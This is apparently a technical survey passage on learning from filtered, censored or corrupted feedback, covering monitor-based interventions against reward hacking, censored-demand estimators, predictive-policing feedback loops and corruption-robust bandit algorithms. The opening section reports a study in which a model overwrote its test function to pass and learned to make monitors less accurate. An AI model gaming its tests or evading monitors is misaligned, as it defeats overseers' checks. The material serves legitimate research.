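Developers also use filters to stop a model from exploiting flaws in a training task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let the model pass by overwriting the function that tested its code. A monitor flagged suspected cheating. The monitor was either another language model or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The experiments compared dropping the flagged episodes with penalising them, over ten runs for each set-up.

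The reward was 3 for passing the tests plus 0.5 for code that compiled. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3, cheating earns an average of 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25, so the penalty makes honesty the better strategy. Dropping the flagged episodes instead would favor cheating, according to the policy-gradient argument. Cheating would earn 3.5 when the monitor missed it, and the episodes it caught would not affect the update. An honest attempt with a 35% success rate earns about 1.55 without false alarms. Relative to that baseline, cheating has an average advantage of 0.1 × (3.5 − 1.55), or about 0.2. Better detection shrinks this advantage but removes it only at 100%.

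The results partly agree. Across the experiments, there was less cheating when the monitor gave a stronger signal, and dropping flagged episodes gives the weakest signal. Cheating still emerged in some runs where the learner dropped episodes flagged by a probe, and dropping episodes didn't help when the monitor was a language model.

Penalties based on Wong and colleagues' monitors failed to prevent cheating in most runs, although simulated monitors of similar or lower accuracy worked better when their errors were random. A penalty also rewards the model for changing in ways that make the monitor less accurate. Dropping avoided that side effect entirely when the monitor was a probe, and Wong and colleagues recommend it in that case. At the strongest penalty setting, where the penalty rose with the monitor's score and carried double weight, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong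 answers.

In a second task, the model answered medical questions and could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Dropping, combined with a more sensitive threshold and easier problems, reduced this behaviour to the rate of a model trained without the loophole. In a third task, writing biographies, dropping made the results slightly worse.

Penalties look better when detection relies on the true outcome. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a flat penalty for detected cheating let the true reward recover and keep improving throughout training. Raising the penalty also cut cheating on two coding benchmarks outside the training tasks, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. Few deployed controllers have such reliable labels, but some faults are easy to detect with certainty. For example, a parser can determine whether a tool call is valid, so penalties for invalid calls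 involve little of the uncertainty that complicates penalties for cheating.

### When a penalty makes the agent passive

Penalising every invalid action can also go wrong. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated attacker on a ten-node network with no defender. The attacker could look for weaknesses on a node or use stolen credentials to connect to another one. Many combinations of node, port and credentials were invalid, and whenever the attacker chose an invalid action, the program carried out a random valid one instead, without telling the attacker. They compared three ways of rewarding the attacker's invalid choice.

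| Reward for an invalid choice | Final score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| Whatever the random replacement earned | 283 |
| 0 | 359 |

With the −1 penalty, the agent settled on actions that were always valid but earned nothing. It never tried to connect to another node, so it never progressed through the network. Giving the agent the replacement action's reward avoided this but credited it for actions it had not chosen, which is an example of recording the wrong action.

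The drop to 0 is large enough to take seriously. The ranking of the other two treatments is less certain because the table gives no confidence intervals. In a later test, an attacker trained with the same algorithm and the zero-reward rule scored 321, with a 95% interval of about ±34, which is halfway between 283 and 359.

The policy-gradient comparison also explains the passivity. Suppose 5% of an untrained agent's connection attempts are valid, and a valid one earns a reward of 10. With a penalty of 1 for each invalid attempt, an attempt is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 = −0.45 on average, so a safe but useless action worth 0 is better. With no penalty, an attempt is worth 0.5 on average, and any penalty below about 0.53 would keep it worthwhile.

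By contrast, if Composer broke tool calls mainly on tasks it was likely to fail, it could already make valid ones, so a penalty discouraged the broken calls without discouraging ordinary tool use. The zero reward in the cyber simulation also differs from dropping the record, because Kunz and colleagues kept the episode in training, where an invalid choice earned less than a useful one.

### Separating the policy's faults from the environment's

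A fault comes from the environment if it would have been equally likely whatever the policy did. If a different output in the same situation would have changed the chance of the filter rejecting the observation, the policy can cause the fault and may learn to do so.

Engineers can often check whether an action caused its own rejection by repeating it. A tool call with a misspelled argument will fail every time, while a valid call that failed during an outage will succeed later. When repetition isn't possible, they can compare rejection rates between randomly chosen actions. An outage should cause about the same share of calls to fail on easy and hard tasks, whereas a learned trigger will appear mostly on tasks the policy tends to fail and become more common as training continues.

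| Fault | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs whatever the policy does | A failed hardware counter | Drop the record and leave it out of the baseline |
| The policy causes it and can already avoid it | A broken tool call | Score it as a failed attempt |
| The policy causes it but hasn't learned to avoid it | An invalid connection early in training | Keep it with a reward of 0 or a small penalty, so that trying still beats doing nothing |
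| Either may be the cause | A timeout or a truncated answer | Give a random sample more time, then score the fault by what usually follows |

When it is unclear whether the policy caused a fault, scoring the fault as a failure is usually the safer mistake. If outages destroy 5% of all episodes and the designer scores them −1, trying the hard task from the earlier example is worth −0.62 instead of −0.6, which is still better than a deliberate rejection at −1. Treating a fault the policy caused as an outage gives the policy a way to avoid every likely failure. The exception is a fault that affects one action much more than others. If a useful tool is temporarily down, scoring its failures will teach the policy to avoid it, and the policy may not try it again after the repair.

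A record can also be useless as a measurement but still show an outcome the controller should learn from. Suppose the core-lending controller earns 1 point for each core it lends in a window, and loses 10 points if the customer saturates the window by using every core left to it. Leaving 3 cores earns 7 points but saturates half the windows, so its true average is 2. Leaving 5 earns 5 points and saturates a fifth of the windows, so its true average is 3, the best available. If the filter discards saturated windows altogether, the averages become 7 and 5, and the controller learns to leave 3. The controller should keep the 10-point loss in its reward even if it leaves saturated windows out of its estimate of the customer's need.

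## Estimating correctly from censored and rejected observations

An engineer who knows how data went missing can often correct for the loss. Depending on the method, this requires the limit on each record, the retention probability, a prediction of the missing outcomes, or only a range in which those outcomes must lie.

In each window of the core-lending example, the controller leaves the customer all 10 cores with probability 0.1 and 5 cores otherwise, regardless of the demand it predicts. Over 1,000 windows, the customer needs 2 cores in 500 windows, 4 in 300 and 8 in 200, on average. The controller records every need of 2 or 4 exactly, but it records a need of 8 in only 20 windows, and the other 180 saturate at 5. Discarding the saturated windows gives a mean of 2.88 cores and counting them as 5 gives 3.26, while the true mean is 3.8.

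### Using the limit on each record

A censored likelihood uses each saturated record as a lower bound on the need. The engineer assumes a shape for the distribution of needs, with probability f(y) for a need of y, and chooses its parameters to maximise

Σ log f(yᵢ) over the exact windows + Σ log P(Y ≥ aᵢ) over the saturated windows,

where aᵢ is the number of cores left in window i.

This method works without any full windows, but its estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. For an exponential distribution, the estimated mean is the sum of all the records divided by the number of exact ones. If the controller always left 5 cores, the estimate would be 3,200/800 = 4.0, which is close to the true 3.8 only by luck. The same formula gives 5.0 with 3 cores left and 4.75 with 8. With the right shape and enough data, the estimate would be the same at every limit, so an estimate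 that changes with the limit is a sign that the assumed shape is wrong.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator doesn't assume that the distribution of needs has a particular shape. Statisticians developed it for medical studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. It goes through the possible core needs from lowest to highest. At each level, it takes the windows that needed at least that many cores and had enough cores to show a need of that size exactly, and calculates the fraction that needed exactly that many.

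| Need | Windows that could show it | Windows that did | Share stopping there | Share of all windows above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 500 | 300 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |

The probability of each need is the share of windows that got past the previous one, multiplied by the share of those that stopped at this one. This gives 0.5, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is the true distribution. The 180 saturated windows count in the first two rows but not in the third.

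Standard survival software treats a record censored at 5 as a value above 5, but a window can also saturate when the need is exactly 5. Entering the limit as 4.5 includes that case.

Both methods assume that the limit is unrelated to the need, at least among windows with the same context. A controller that predicts demand well breaks this assumption. Suppose it leaves 10 cores whenever the customer is about to need 8, and 3 cores otherwise. All 300 windows that need 4 cores then saturate at 3, and Kaplan-Meier assigns their probability to 8, which makes the estimated mean 5.0 cores. Random full windows avoid this problem, but SmartHarvest's widened allocation doesn't, because it comes after busy windows.

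### Learning from shortages of unknown size

Chen, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring*, apply an assumed shape inside a controller that reserves capacity for generative AI services. Its prediction sets the capacity, and the capacity limits how much demand it can observe. If it learns only from the periods without a shortage, its estimate drifts downwards, even when it also trains on complete historical data. Let D be the demand, A the capacity, and ρ the weight on the new data. The learner then aims at

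(1 − ρ) × E[D] + ρ × E[D | D ≤ A],

which is below E[D] whenever shortages can occur.

Suppose the core-lending controller could allocate fractions of a core and starts at the correct mean of 3.8, but records only needs of 2 cores. If it gives half the weight to complete history and half to the new records, its target becomes 0.5 × 3.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.9. The target then stays at 2.9, so the old data limits the error but doesn't remove it.

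Chen and colleagues therefore give the controller a substitute reward after a shortage:

−2 × (estimated demand − capacity) × (1 + β × n).

The factor 2 is the cost of each unit of shortage, double the cost of a unit of excess. The number of consecutive shortages, n, counts only up to a cap, and β sets how fast the penalty grows. If demand is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its expected value above a capacity a is

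μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (a − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability.

In the core-lending example, μ is 3.8 and σ is 2.27, so the formula estimates a need of 6.4 cores in windows that saturate at 5. The true need is 8, so the estimated shortage is 1.4 cores instead of 3. The estimate still moves the controller in the right direction, because Chen and colleagues prove that more capacity always improves the substitute reward under the normal assumption. The controller therefore keeps raising its capacity until it can measure demand exactly again.

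The experiments replayed demand records from Alibaba's cloud and hid any demand above the controller's chosen capacity. Removing the substitute reward raised the total cost of shortages and excess by 24% to 58% across three datasets. Two of the datasets came from the same 23 hours of image-generation traffic, and testing used the last fifth of that period, less than five hours. The simulation also capped demand at the highest level in the training data, so it never tested demand above that level.

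The claim that the full system consistently beats its rivals is overstated. On one dataset, using a different forecasting model lowered the cost from 5.4 to 4.3. The comparison also omitted a controller based on the Kaplan-Meier estimator, although Chen and colleagues cite a 2011 inventory method that uses it.

### Weighting by the retention probability

Inverse-probability weighting counts each kept record 1/π times, where π is its retention probability. With K equal to 1 for a kept record and 0 for a lost one, the estimate from n windows is

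(1/n) × Σ KᵢYᵢ/πᵢ.

For any given outcome, K averages π, so KY/π averages Y and the estimate has no bias. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

Here π is known because the controller chose the allocations at random. It always records a need of 2 or 4, so π is 1, and it records a need of 8 only in full windows, so π is 0.1. Each recorded 8 therefore counts ten times, and the estimate is (500 × 2 + 300 × 4 + 20 × 10 × 8)/1,000 = 3.8 cores.

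The drawback is a larger random error. The number of recorded 8s typically varies by about 4 from one run of 1,000 windows to the next, and each recorded 8 adds 0.08 to the estimate.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, divided by the number of windows | 3.8 | 0.35 |
| Average of the full windows only | 3.8 | 0.23 |
| Weighting, divided by the sum of the weights | 3.8 | 0.19 |
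| Kaplan-Meier | 3.8 | 0.07 |
| Average if every window were exact | 3.8 | 0.07 |

The basic weighted estimate is worse than ignoring the 900 other windows. Dividing by the sum of the weights helps because an unusually high number of 8s then raises both the numerator and the denominator. Kaplan-Meier does best because it also counts the saturated windows. The example favors Kaplan-Meier, though, because every need above 5 is the same. If half those needs were 6 and half were 10, its standard error would be about 0.11.

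Exploring less makes weighting much worse. If the controller uses full windows only 1% of the time, each recorded 8 gets a weight of 100 and the standard error rises to 1.13. In about 13% of runs, the controller records no 8 and estimates about 2.2. Capping the weights reduces the random error but brings back some of the bias. In the original example, a cap of 5 would lower the average estimate to 3.0.

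If the controller always leaves 5 cores, π is zero for a need of 8, and weighting cannot work because there are no recorded 8s to weight. Positivity is the requirement that π be above zero for every outcome that matters. When it fails, the engineer has to explore, assume a shape for the distribution of needs, or accept a range of answers.

Exploration lowers the average score. Under the earlier rule, which gives 1 point per lent core and deducts 10 for saturation, leaving 5 cores earns an average of 3 points and leaving all 10 earns none. Leaving all 10 in 10% of windows therefore lowers the average by 0.3 points per window.

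*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) analyses how often a forecaster should explore when it sees only some outcomes, like a lender who learns about repayment only after granting a loan. With probability γ, the algorithm explores by making a forecast that is certain to reveal the outcome. It trains only on those rounds, with weight 1/γ. Over T rounds, exploration adds an error of order γT and the weights add one of order √T/γ. These balance at γ = T^(−1/4), for a total error of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. For 10,000 rounds, this means exploring about 10% of the time, with an error of order 1,000 instead of the 100 possible when every outcome is visible. These figures leave out constants, and the proof assumes that a forecast does not change the outcome it predicts.

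### Discarding records to remove a bias

Some learners don't accept weights. For these, the controller can discard records at random so that those remaining have the right proportions. In the example, it could keep every recorded 8 and one in ten of the other exact records. That leaves 50 needs of 2, 30 of 4 and 20 of 8, with a mean of 3.8 cores, but it discards 720 correct records.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to software that sends police where it predicts crime. Officers discover crime only where they go, and their reports train the next prediction. The paper models this loop as an urn holding balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day the program draws a ball to decide where to send an officer, puts the ball back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

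If the chance of finding a crime on a visit is 10% in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the program eventually sends all its patrols to the second. If the chances are equal, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start. Adding crimes reported by residents weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

The correction discards a discovered crime with the same probability with which the program sent the officer there. If patrols go to neighbourhood A 90% of the time, the program discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. More generally, let p be the probability of a visit to A, and let a and b be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to A and to B. The daily chances of adding a record are then

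p × a × (1 − p) for A, and (1 − p) × b × p for B.

Both expressions contain the factor p(1 − p), so the new records arrive in the ratio a to b however the program divides the patrols. Ensign and colleagues describe the method as a version of Horvitz-Thompson that discards records instead of weighting them. It discards most records when patrols are very uneven. If one area gets 90% of the patrols and crime rates are equal, it keeps 18% of the records.

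The team also simulated a year of patrols in Oakland 300 times with PredPol, a commercial program, using estimated drug use as the true crime rate. Without the correction, the predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right split. With it, they fluctuated around the right split, which was 56.7% to 43.3% for the two districts with the most recorded incidents. The correction filtered only PredPol's input, so it required no changes to the program.

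The method mainly assumes that officers find crime in proportion to its true rate wherever they go. If they search harder in one district, the corrected records will still overstate crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the method may be harder to apply with many districts, because each is then less likely to be visited.

### Adding a test signal

Control engineers have long dealt with the same difficulty in closed-loop identification, which means measuring how a system responds while a controller is running it. Feedback makes the system's input depend on the disturbances the controller is meant to cancel, so simply comparing input and output can give a badly wrong estimate of the system's response.

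Suppose a heater raises a room's temperature by 2 degrees per unit of power, u, while the weather changes it by e degrees. With power, weather and temperature all measured from their usual levels, the temperature is y = 2u + e. A controller that anticipates the weather perfectly sets u = −e/2, so the temperature never changes. Someone who fits a line to temperature against power would get a slope of 2 + Cov(u, e)/Var(u) = 2 − 2 = 0 and conclude that the heater does nothing.

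Recording the weather doesn't help, because the controller always uses the same power setting in a given kind of weather, which violates the positivity assumption.

The standard solution is to add a small random signal, r, that is independent of the weather. The power becomes u = −e/2 + r and the temperature becomes y = 2r, so fitting y to r gives the correct slope of 2. Fitting y to the total power u gives the wrong slope because u still contains the response to the weather. If r and e/2 have equal variance, that slope is 1.

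Only the frequencies that SmartOverclock chooses at random can serve as this kind of test signal, because the learner otherwise raises the frequency when it predicts heavy work.

### Combining weights with predictions

A doubly robust estimator starts with a prediction for every record and uses weighting only to correct the prediction's errors. If m(X) is the predicted outcome in context X and π(X) is the retention probability there, the estimate is

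(1/n) × Σ [m(Xᵢ) + Kᵢ/π(Xᵢ) × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))].

The doubly robust estimator approaches the true mean if either the outcome model m or the retention probability model π is correct. This holds only if the loss of a record depends on the context and not on the outcome itself, and if records from every context have some chance of being kept.

Suppose the controller leaves all 10 cores in 1,000 windows, but the age check discards half the records from busy windows. The mean need is 2.6 cores in the 500 quiet windows and 5.0 in the 500 busy windows, so the true mean is 3.8. Averaging only the kept records gives 3.4. The next table shows the doubly robust estimate when the values for quiet windows are right but those for busy windows may be wrong.

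| Predicted need when busy (truth 5.0) | Assumed retention when busy (truth 0.5) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 5.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.61 |

In the second row, the busy records that were kept exceed the prediction by 1 core on average, and the correct weights add exactly the missing amount. In the third row, the prediction has no average error, so the wrong weights don't matter.

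### Bandits with missing outcomes

*Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi et al., 2024) builds estimators of this kind into upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which choose the action with the highest plausible reward given the evidence so far. The learner also sees an auxiliary variable, such as how long a visitor stayed on a page, and the reward must have some chance of being observed for every combination of action and auxiliary value.

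If rewards go missing completely at random, a learner that ignores the gaps has regret at most of order √(nT log T/γ) for n actions and T rounds, where γ is the share of rewards it observes. Observing a quarter of the rewards instead of all of them therefore doubles the bound.

If the loss depends on the auxiliary variable, the algorithm averages the observed rewards separately for each value of that variable. It then combines these averages according to how often each value occurs across all rounds, including those with no observed reward. When the variable has few values and the algorithm uses simple averages, weighting and doubly robust estimation give the same answer as this method. They become useful when the variable is continuous or has many values.

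Ignoring the auxiliary variable can lead a learner to choose the worse option. Suppose half of article A's readers stay for a long time, 90% of those like it, and all of them rate it. The other half leave quickly, only 10% of them like it, and one in five rates it. Then 77% of the ratings are positive, although only 50% of readers like the article. Everyone rates article B, and 60% like it. A learner that uses only the ratings will choose A and lose 0.1 per round for as long as it runs.

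A better rule for using the ratings would not help. A third article could get the same ratings as A but have silent readers who are as satisfied as those who rated it. Then 77% of its readers would like it, and it really would be better than B. Without the reading times, the learner cannot tell that article from A. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that for any policy without access to the auxiliary variable, there is a problem of this kind in which its regret grows linearly with time.

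Their simulation is less convincing than the proof. Standard UCB's regret grew almost linearly over 100,000 rounds, which they attribute to bias. But the best action appears to have a mean reward between 0.6 and 1 for every auxiliary value, while the other actions have at most 0.4. Selective loss of observations could not reverse that ranking, so something other than bias may explain the regret.

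Missing rewards also affect how much a learner explores. *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that, in simulated clinical trials with two treatments, exploratory algorithms kept choosing the treatment with more missing results because they had less information about it. Filling each gap with the treatment's current average reduced the problem. A filter that discards records can also cause this extra exploration. If it keeps 20 of an action's 100 records, a typical UCB bonus for uncertainty is √5 (about 2.2) times as large as with all 100.

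### When the outcome itself affects retention

An auxiliary variable can sometimes identify the mean even when the outcome determines whether it is observed. Suppose readers who dislike an article are less likely to rate it, and 1,000 visits produce these counts:

| | Rated, liked | Rated, disliked | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long visit | 320 | 40 | 140 |
| Short visit | 80 | 160 | 260 |

Assume that among readers with the same opinion, the length of the visit doesn't affect whether they rate. Let x be the number of silent readers who liked the article for each one who rated it, and let y be the same ratio for those who disliked it. Then

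320x + 40y = 140 and 80x + 160y = 260.

The solution is x = 0.25 and y = 1.5, so 400 × 1.25 = 500 people liked it and 200 × 2.5 = 500 disliked it. The true approval rate is therefore 50%, although 67% of the ratings are positive.

Mahrooghi and colleagues use the same approach for any finite number of outcomes. They also require the auxiliary variable to be informative enough for the equations to have a single solution. If long and short visits had the same mix of opinions, the two equations would be equivalent. If the mixes differed only slightly, small errors in the counts would cause large errors in x and y, so the method also assumes a limit on this sensitivity. Every outcome needs some chance of being observed, so the method cannot recover a need of 8 cores if the controller always leaves 5.

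### Bounds when the data cannot give an answer

When no other remedy applies, the controller can compute the range of answers consistent with its data. If it always leaves 5 cores, it can determine that half the needs are 2 cores, 30% are 4, and 20% are between 5 and 10. The mean therefore lies between 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.2 cores and 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.2 cores.

Even a wide range can be enough to identify the worthwhile experiment. Under the same reward rule, leaving 6 cores would earn 4 points minus a saturation penalty of up to 2, so it could be better or worse than leaving 5, which earns 3. Leaving 7 or more can't earn more than 3, and the controller already has data showing that leaving 4 or fewer is worse, so it only has to try leaving 6. It would find that a fifth of those windows saturate, for an average of 2 points, and return to 5 without learning the mean.

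In some problems, the feedback cannot show which choice is better. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026) study one such problem in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*: how to edit the file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. Session records show whether the agent followed an instruction and may reveal harm, but they don't show how much the instruction helped. Without that information, every policy for editing the file has linear regret in some cases. For example, deleting the instructions that the agent ignores most often can remove a valuable one and keep a useless one.

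Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, use bounds in a model that the decision-maker repeatedly retrains. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they predict. Selective labels are outcomes seen only for accepted cases, such as whether people who received loans repaid them. Earlier research gave conditions under which retraining on complete data converges to a stable model, one optimal for the population it produces. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a single retraining step on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far from the correct one as the allowed parameters permit, even if the population never changes.

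Their method uses the recorded outcome for each accepted applicant and a nearly worst-case loss for each rejected one. To limit how bad the worst case can be, it assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. For example, if the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of difference, and an accepted applicant has a 60% chance, then a rejected applicant 2 units away must have a chance between 30% and 90%. Comparisons with other accepted applicants can narrow this range. They prove that, under the conditions for stability, retraining with this loss eventually stays within a fixed distance of the stable model, but they don't prove that it converges.

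The method closely matched training on complete data in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per round. The average range for rejected applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points. A doubly robust estimator diverged, probably because rejected applicants can never provide a label under a strict acceptance threshold.

The main experiments assumed that the limit of 0.15 was known. Setting it 50% too high increased the final distance to the stable model from 0.212 to 0.282. Setting it 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159, but doing so can exclude the truth and invalidate the guarantee. Data from accepted applicants alone cannot determine the limit, so in a further experiment Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

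## Choosing a bandit algorithm that tolerates corrupted rewards

Some corrupted rewards will pass every check and filter described so far. Certain bandit algorithms limit the damage without trying to identify the bad records. They make choices that limited corruption cannot overturn, and proofs bound the reward they can lose for a given amount of corruption.

### Measuring the corruption

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let r(t, a) be the reward action a would truly earn in round t, and let r′(t, a) be the reward the learner would record. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, define the corruption budget as

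C = Σ over rounds t of the largest |r′(t, a) − r(t, a)| for any action a.

A false click adds 1 to C. If a range check keeps all recorded rewards between 0 and 1, C can't exceed the number of rounds with an altered reward.

The proofs assume an adversary who uses this budget in the most harmful way, so their guarantees also cover accidental faults. A weak adversary must fix the change to every action's reward before the learner draws its action. He may know the probability of each action, but not which one will be drawn. A strong adversary sees the chosen action and its reward before choosing the change, like a bot that checks which advertisement appears before deciding whether to click.

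In papers on strong adversaries, C usually includes only changes to the chosen action's reward, so it can be smaller for the same corruption. Suppose a counter inflates the reward by 0.01 at the highest clock speed. Under the weak-adversary definition, C grows by 0.01 every round, whether or not the controller uses that speed, and reaches 10,000 after a million rounds. If the controller uses that speed in only one round out of 30, C is about 333 under the strong-adversary definition.

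The strong model fits distortion caused by the action better, because it counts only the errors that reach the learner and allows them to depend on the action drawn. The weak model can also describe distortion that is fixed in advance for each action, as in this example, but it gives a higher corruption count.

### How a few altered rewards defeat ordinary algorithms

A common upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm chooses the action with the highest value of

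average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the action by round t. Suppose action A earns 0.6 on average and action B earns 0.5, and an attacker changes A's reward to 0 every time the learner tries it. A's score then consists only of the bonus, which exceeds B's average of 0.5 only while n is below 8 ln t. In a million rounds, the learner tries A about 110 times. The attacker's changes add up to about 66, and the learner loses about 100,000 by choosing B in almost every round.

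This learner recovers if the attack stops, because each true reward from A raises its score. An elimination algorithm may not. It tries all remaining actions equally often, and permanently drops any action whose average is below the highest by more than

2√(L/n), with L = ln(2KT/δ).

K is the number of actions, T is the number of rounds, and δ is the accepted probability of error. With two actions, a million rounds and δ = 1%, L is 19.8, and the same attack removes A after about 320 trials. By then the attacker has used about 190 units of corruption and can stop, but the learner keeps choosing B.

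An attacker doesn't need to know the true averages. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack that estimates them during the run:

1. The attacker picks a target action that he wants the learner to prefer.
2. When the learner chooses the target, he leaves the reward alone.
3. When it chooses another action, he lowers the reward just enough to keep that action's average below the target's by a safe margin.

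The learner soon stops choosing the other actions, so the attacker has few rewards left to alter. If he raised the target action's reward instead, he would have to alter it in nearly every round.

The total change to the rewards that this attack needs grows only in proportion to log T against both UCB and a greedy learner whose exploration rate falls as 1/t. In a simulation with a gap of 0.1 between two actions, the greedy learner chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. In another simulation, UCB chose the worse action in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total change needed against UCB to the order of √log T and proved a lower bound close to it. Jun and colleagues put no limit on the size of a single change, so a range check would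 block the largest ones.

Continued exploration increases the total corruption the attack requires. Suppose a learner chooses between two actions at random in 10% of rounds, and their mean rewards differ by 0.1. On clean data, it tries the worse action in 5% of rounds and loses 5,000 in reward over a million rounds. To make it prefer the worse action, the attacker has to lower the better action's reward by slightly more than 0.1 in another 5% of rounds, a total corruption of about 5,000.

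This near-equality is an example of a general result. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, adapt earlier proofs to show that if an algorithm's regret on clean data is R, a strong adversary can use total corruption of order R to make it lose a fixed amount per round. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can steer any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero, with an amount of corruption per round that also goes to zero. This includes algorithms designed for rewards that change arbitrarily. An algorithm can therefore tolerate more corruption only by accepting more regret on clean data.

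### Widening the margin for error

If the designer can set an upper limit on C, the simplest defence is to make elimination more cautious. Corruption of C can shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the algorithm drops an action only if its average is below the highest by more than

2(√(L/n) + C/n).

Wang, Zuo and colleagues prove that this algorithm's regret is at most of order

Σ log T/Δ + KC,

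where the sum covers all the worse actions and Δ is each one's gap, its true average reward subtracted from that of the best action. The bound holds even against a strong adversary. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order KC in every case. Suppose one action pays a small reward ε and the others pay nothing, and the adversary changes ε to 0 whenever the learner finds it. He can do this C/ε times. To find the paying action, the learner may have to try about half the actions that many times each, losing ε per trial.

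The wider margin reduces the reward even if no corruption occurs. The next table shows the loss for two actions with a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and δ = 1%, assuming that the measured averages equal the true ones.

| Assumed limit on C | Trials before the worse action is dropped | Reward lost on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,920 | 792 |
| 100 | 11,600 | 1,160 |
| 1,000 | 37,200 | 3,720 |
| 10,000 | 244,000 | 24,400 |

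Protecting against 100 units of corruption adds little regret here, but protecting against 10,000 adds about a quarter of the 100,000 that the learner would incur by always choosing the worse action. If the true C exceeds the assumed limit, the guarantee no longer applies.

The same margin gives a valid confidence interval for each action's true mean: the average reward ± (√(L/n) + C/n). After 10,000 trials with C at most 100, the margin is 0.045 for chance plus 0.01 for corruption. The interval holds even though the learner chooses when to try each action, because L accounts for possible errors across all actions and rounds together.

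### Randomised defences against a weak adversary

A designer who can't limit C in advance can use randomness. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the elimination algorithm in parallel:

1. The program creates about log₂ T copies, which is 20 for a million rounds.
2. In each round, it selects copy number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), with the small remaining probability going to copy 1. Only the selected copy chooses an action and learns from the reward.
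3. When a copy drops an action, every copy that runs more often drops it too.
4. If the selected copy has no actions left, the program uses an action from the most frequently run copy that still has one.

If C is 64, copy 6 runs in one round out of 64 and receives about one unit of corruption on average. It learns slowly, but its decisions are reliable enough to override those of the faster copies. The algorithm doesn't need C as an input, and its regret is at most on the order of KC × Σ 1/Δ, ignoring logarithms. On clean data, its regret bound is about log T times that of UCB.

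The multiplication by 1/Δ is expensive when the gaps are small. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, remove it with an algorithm called BARBAR, which never drops an action permanently. It works in periods called epochs that grow about fourfold in length:

1. At the start of an epoch, the algorithm estimates each action's gap using only rewards from the previous epoch.
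2. It samples each action in proportion to 1/(estimated gap)². An action with an estimated gap of 1/2 gets 1/64 as many trials as one with an estimated gap of 1/16.
3. It sets a minimum for the estimated gap, which halves each epoch, so that no action takes up too many trials too early.
4. At the end of the epoch, it estimates the gaps again and discards the older data.

A good action that looks bad because of corruption therefore gets more trials in which to recover, and old corruption gradually loses its influence. The regret is of order KC + Σ 1/Δ, ignoring logarithms. Gupta and colleagues also give an example in which BARBAR incurs regret of order KC. The adversary spends an entire epoch making the best action look worthless, which erases what the algorithm had learned. In the next epoch, the algorithm tries all K actions equally often.

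BARBAR's published constants work for the proof but are too large for a real controller. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 1%, the algorithm as written would sample both actions at the same rate throughout the first million rounds. It would lose about 50,000 units of reward relative to always choosing the better action, the same as choosing at random. An engineer would need much smaller constants and would have to test them, since the proof wouldn't cover them.

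No algorithm can do better than a loss of order C in every case, even if it knows C. Gupta and colleagues prove this with an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0 and the other always gives 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2. The swaps add up to about C in corruption and make the actions look identical, so the learner can only guess between them.

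### Regularised algorithms and the √C bound

Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin, 2021) is a follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) algorithm that handles both random and arbitrarily changing rewards. It uses inverse-probability weighting to keep a running estimate of each action's total loss, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. It then draws the next action from a distribution chosen to favour actions with low totals, with a penalty for concentrating on one action. As an action's total rises, its probability falls roughly with the inverse square of the distance between that total and a reference value, so the probability never reaches zero.

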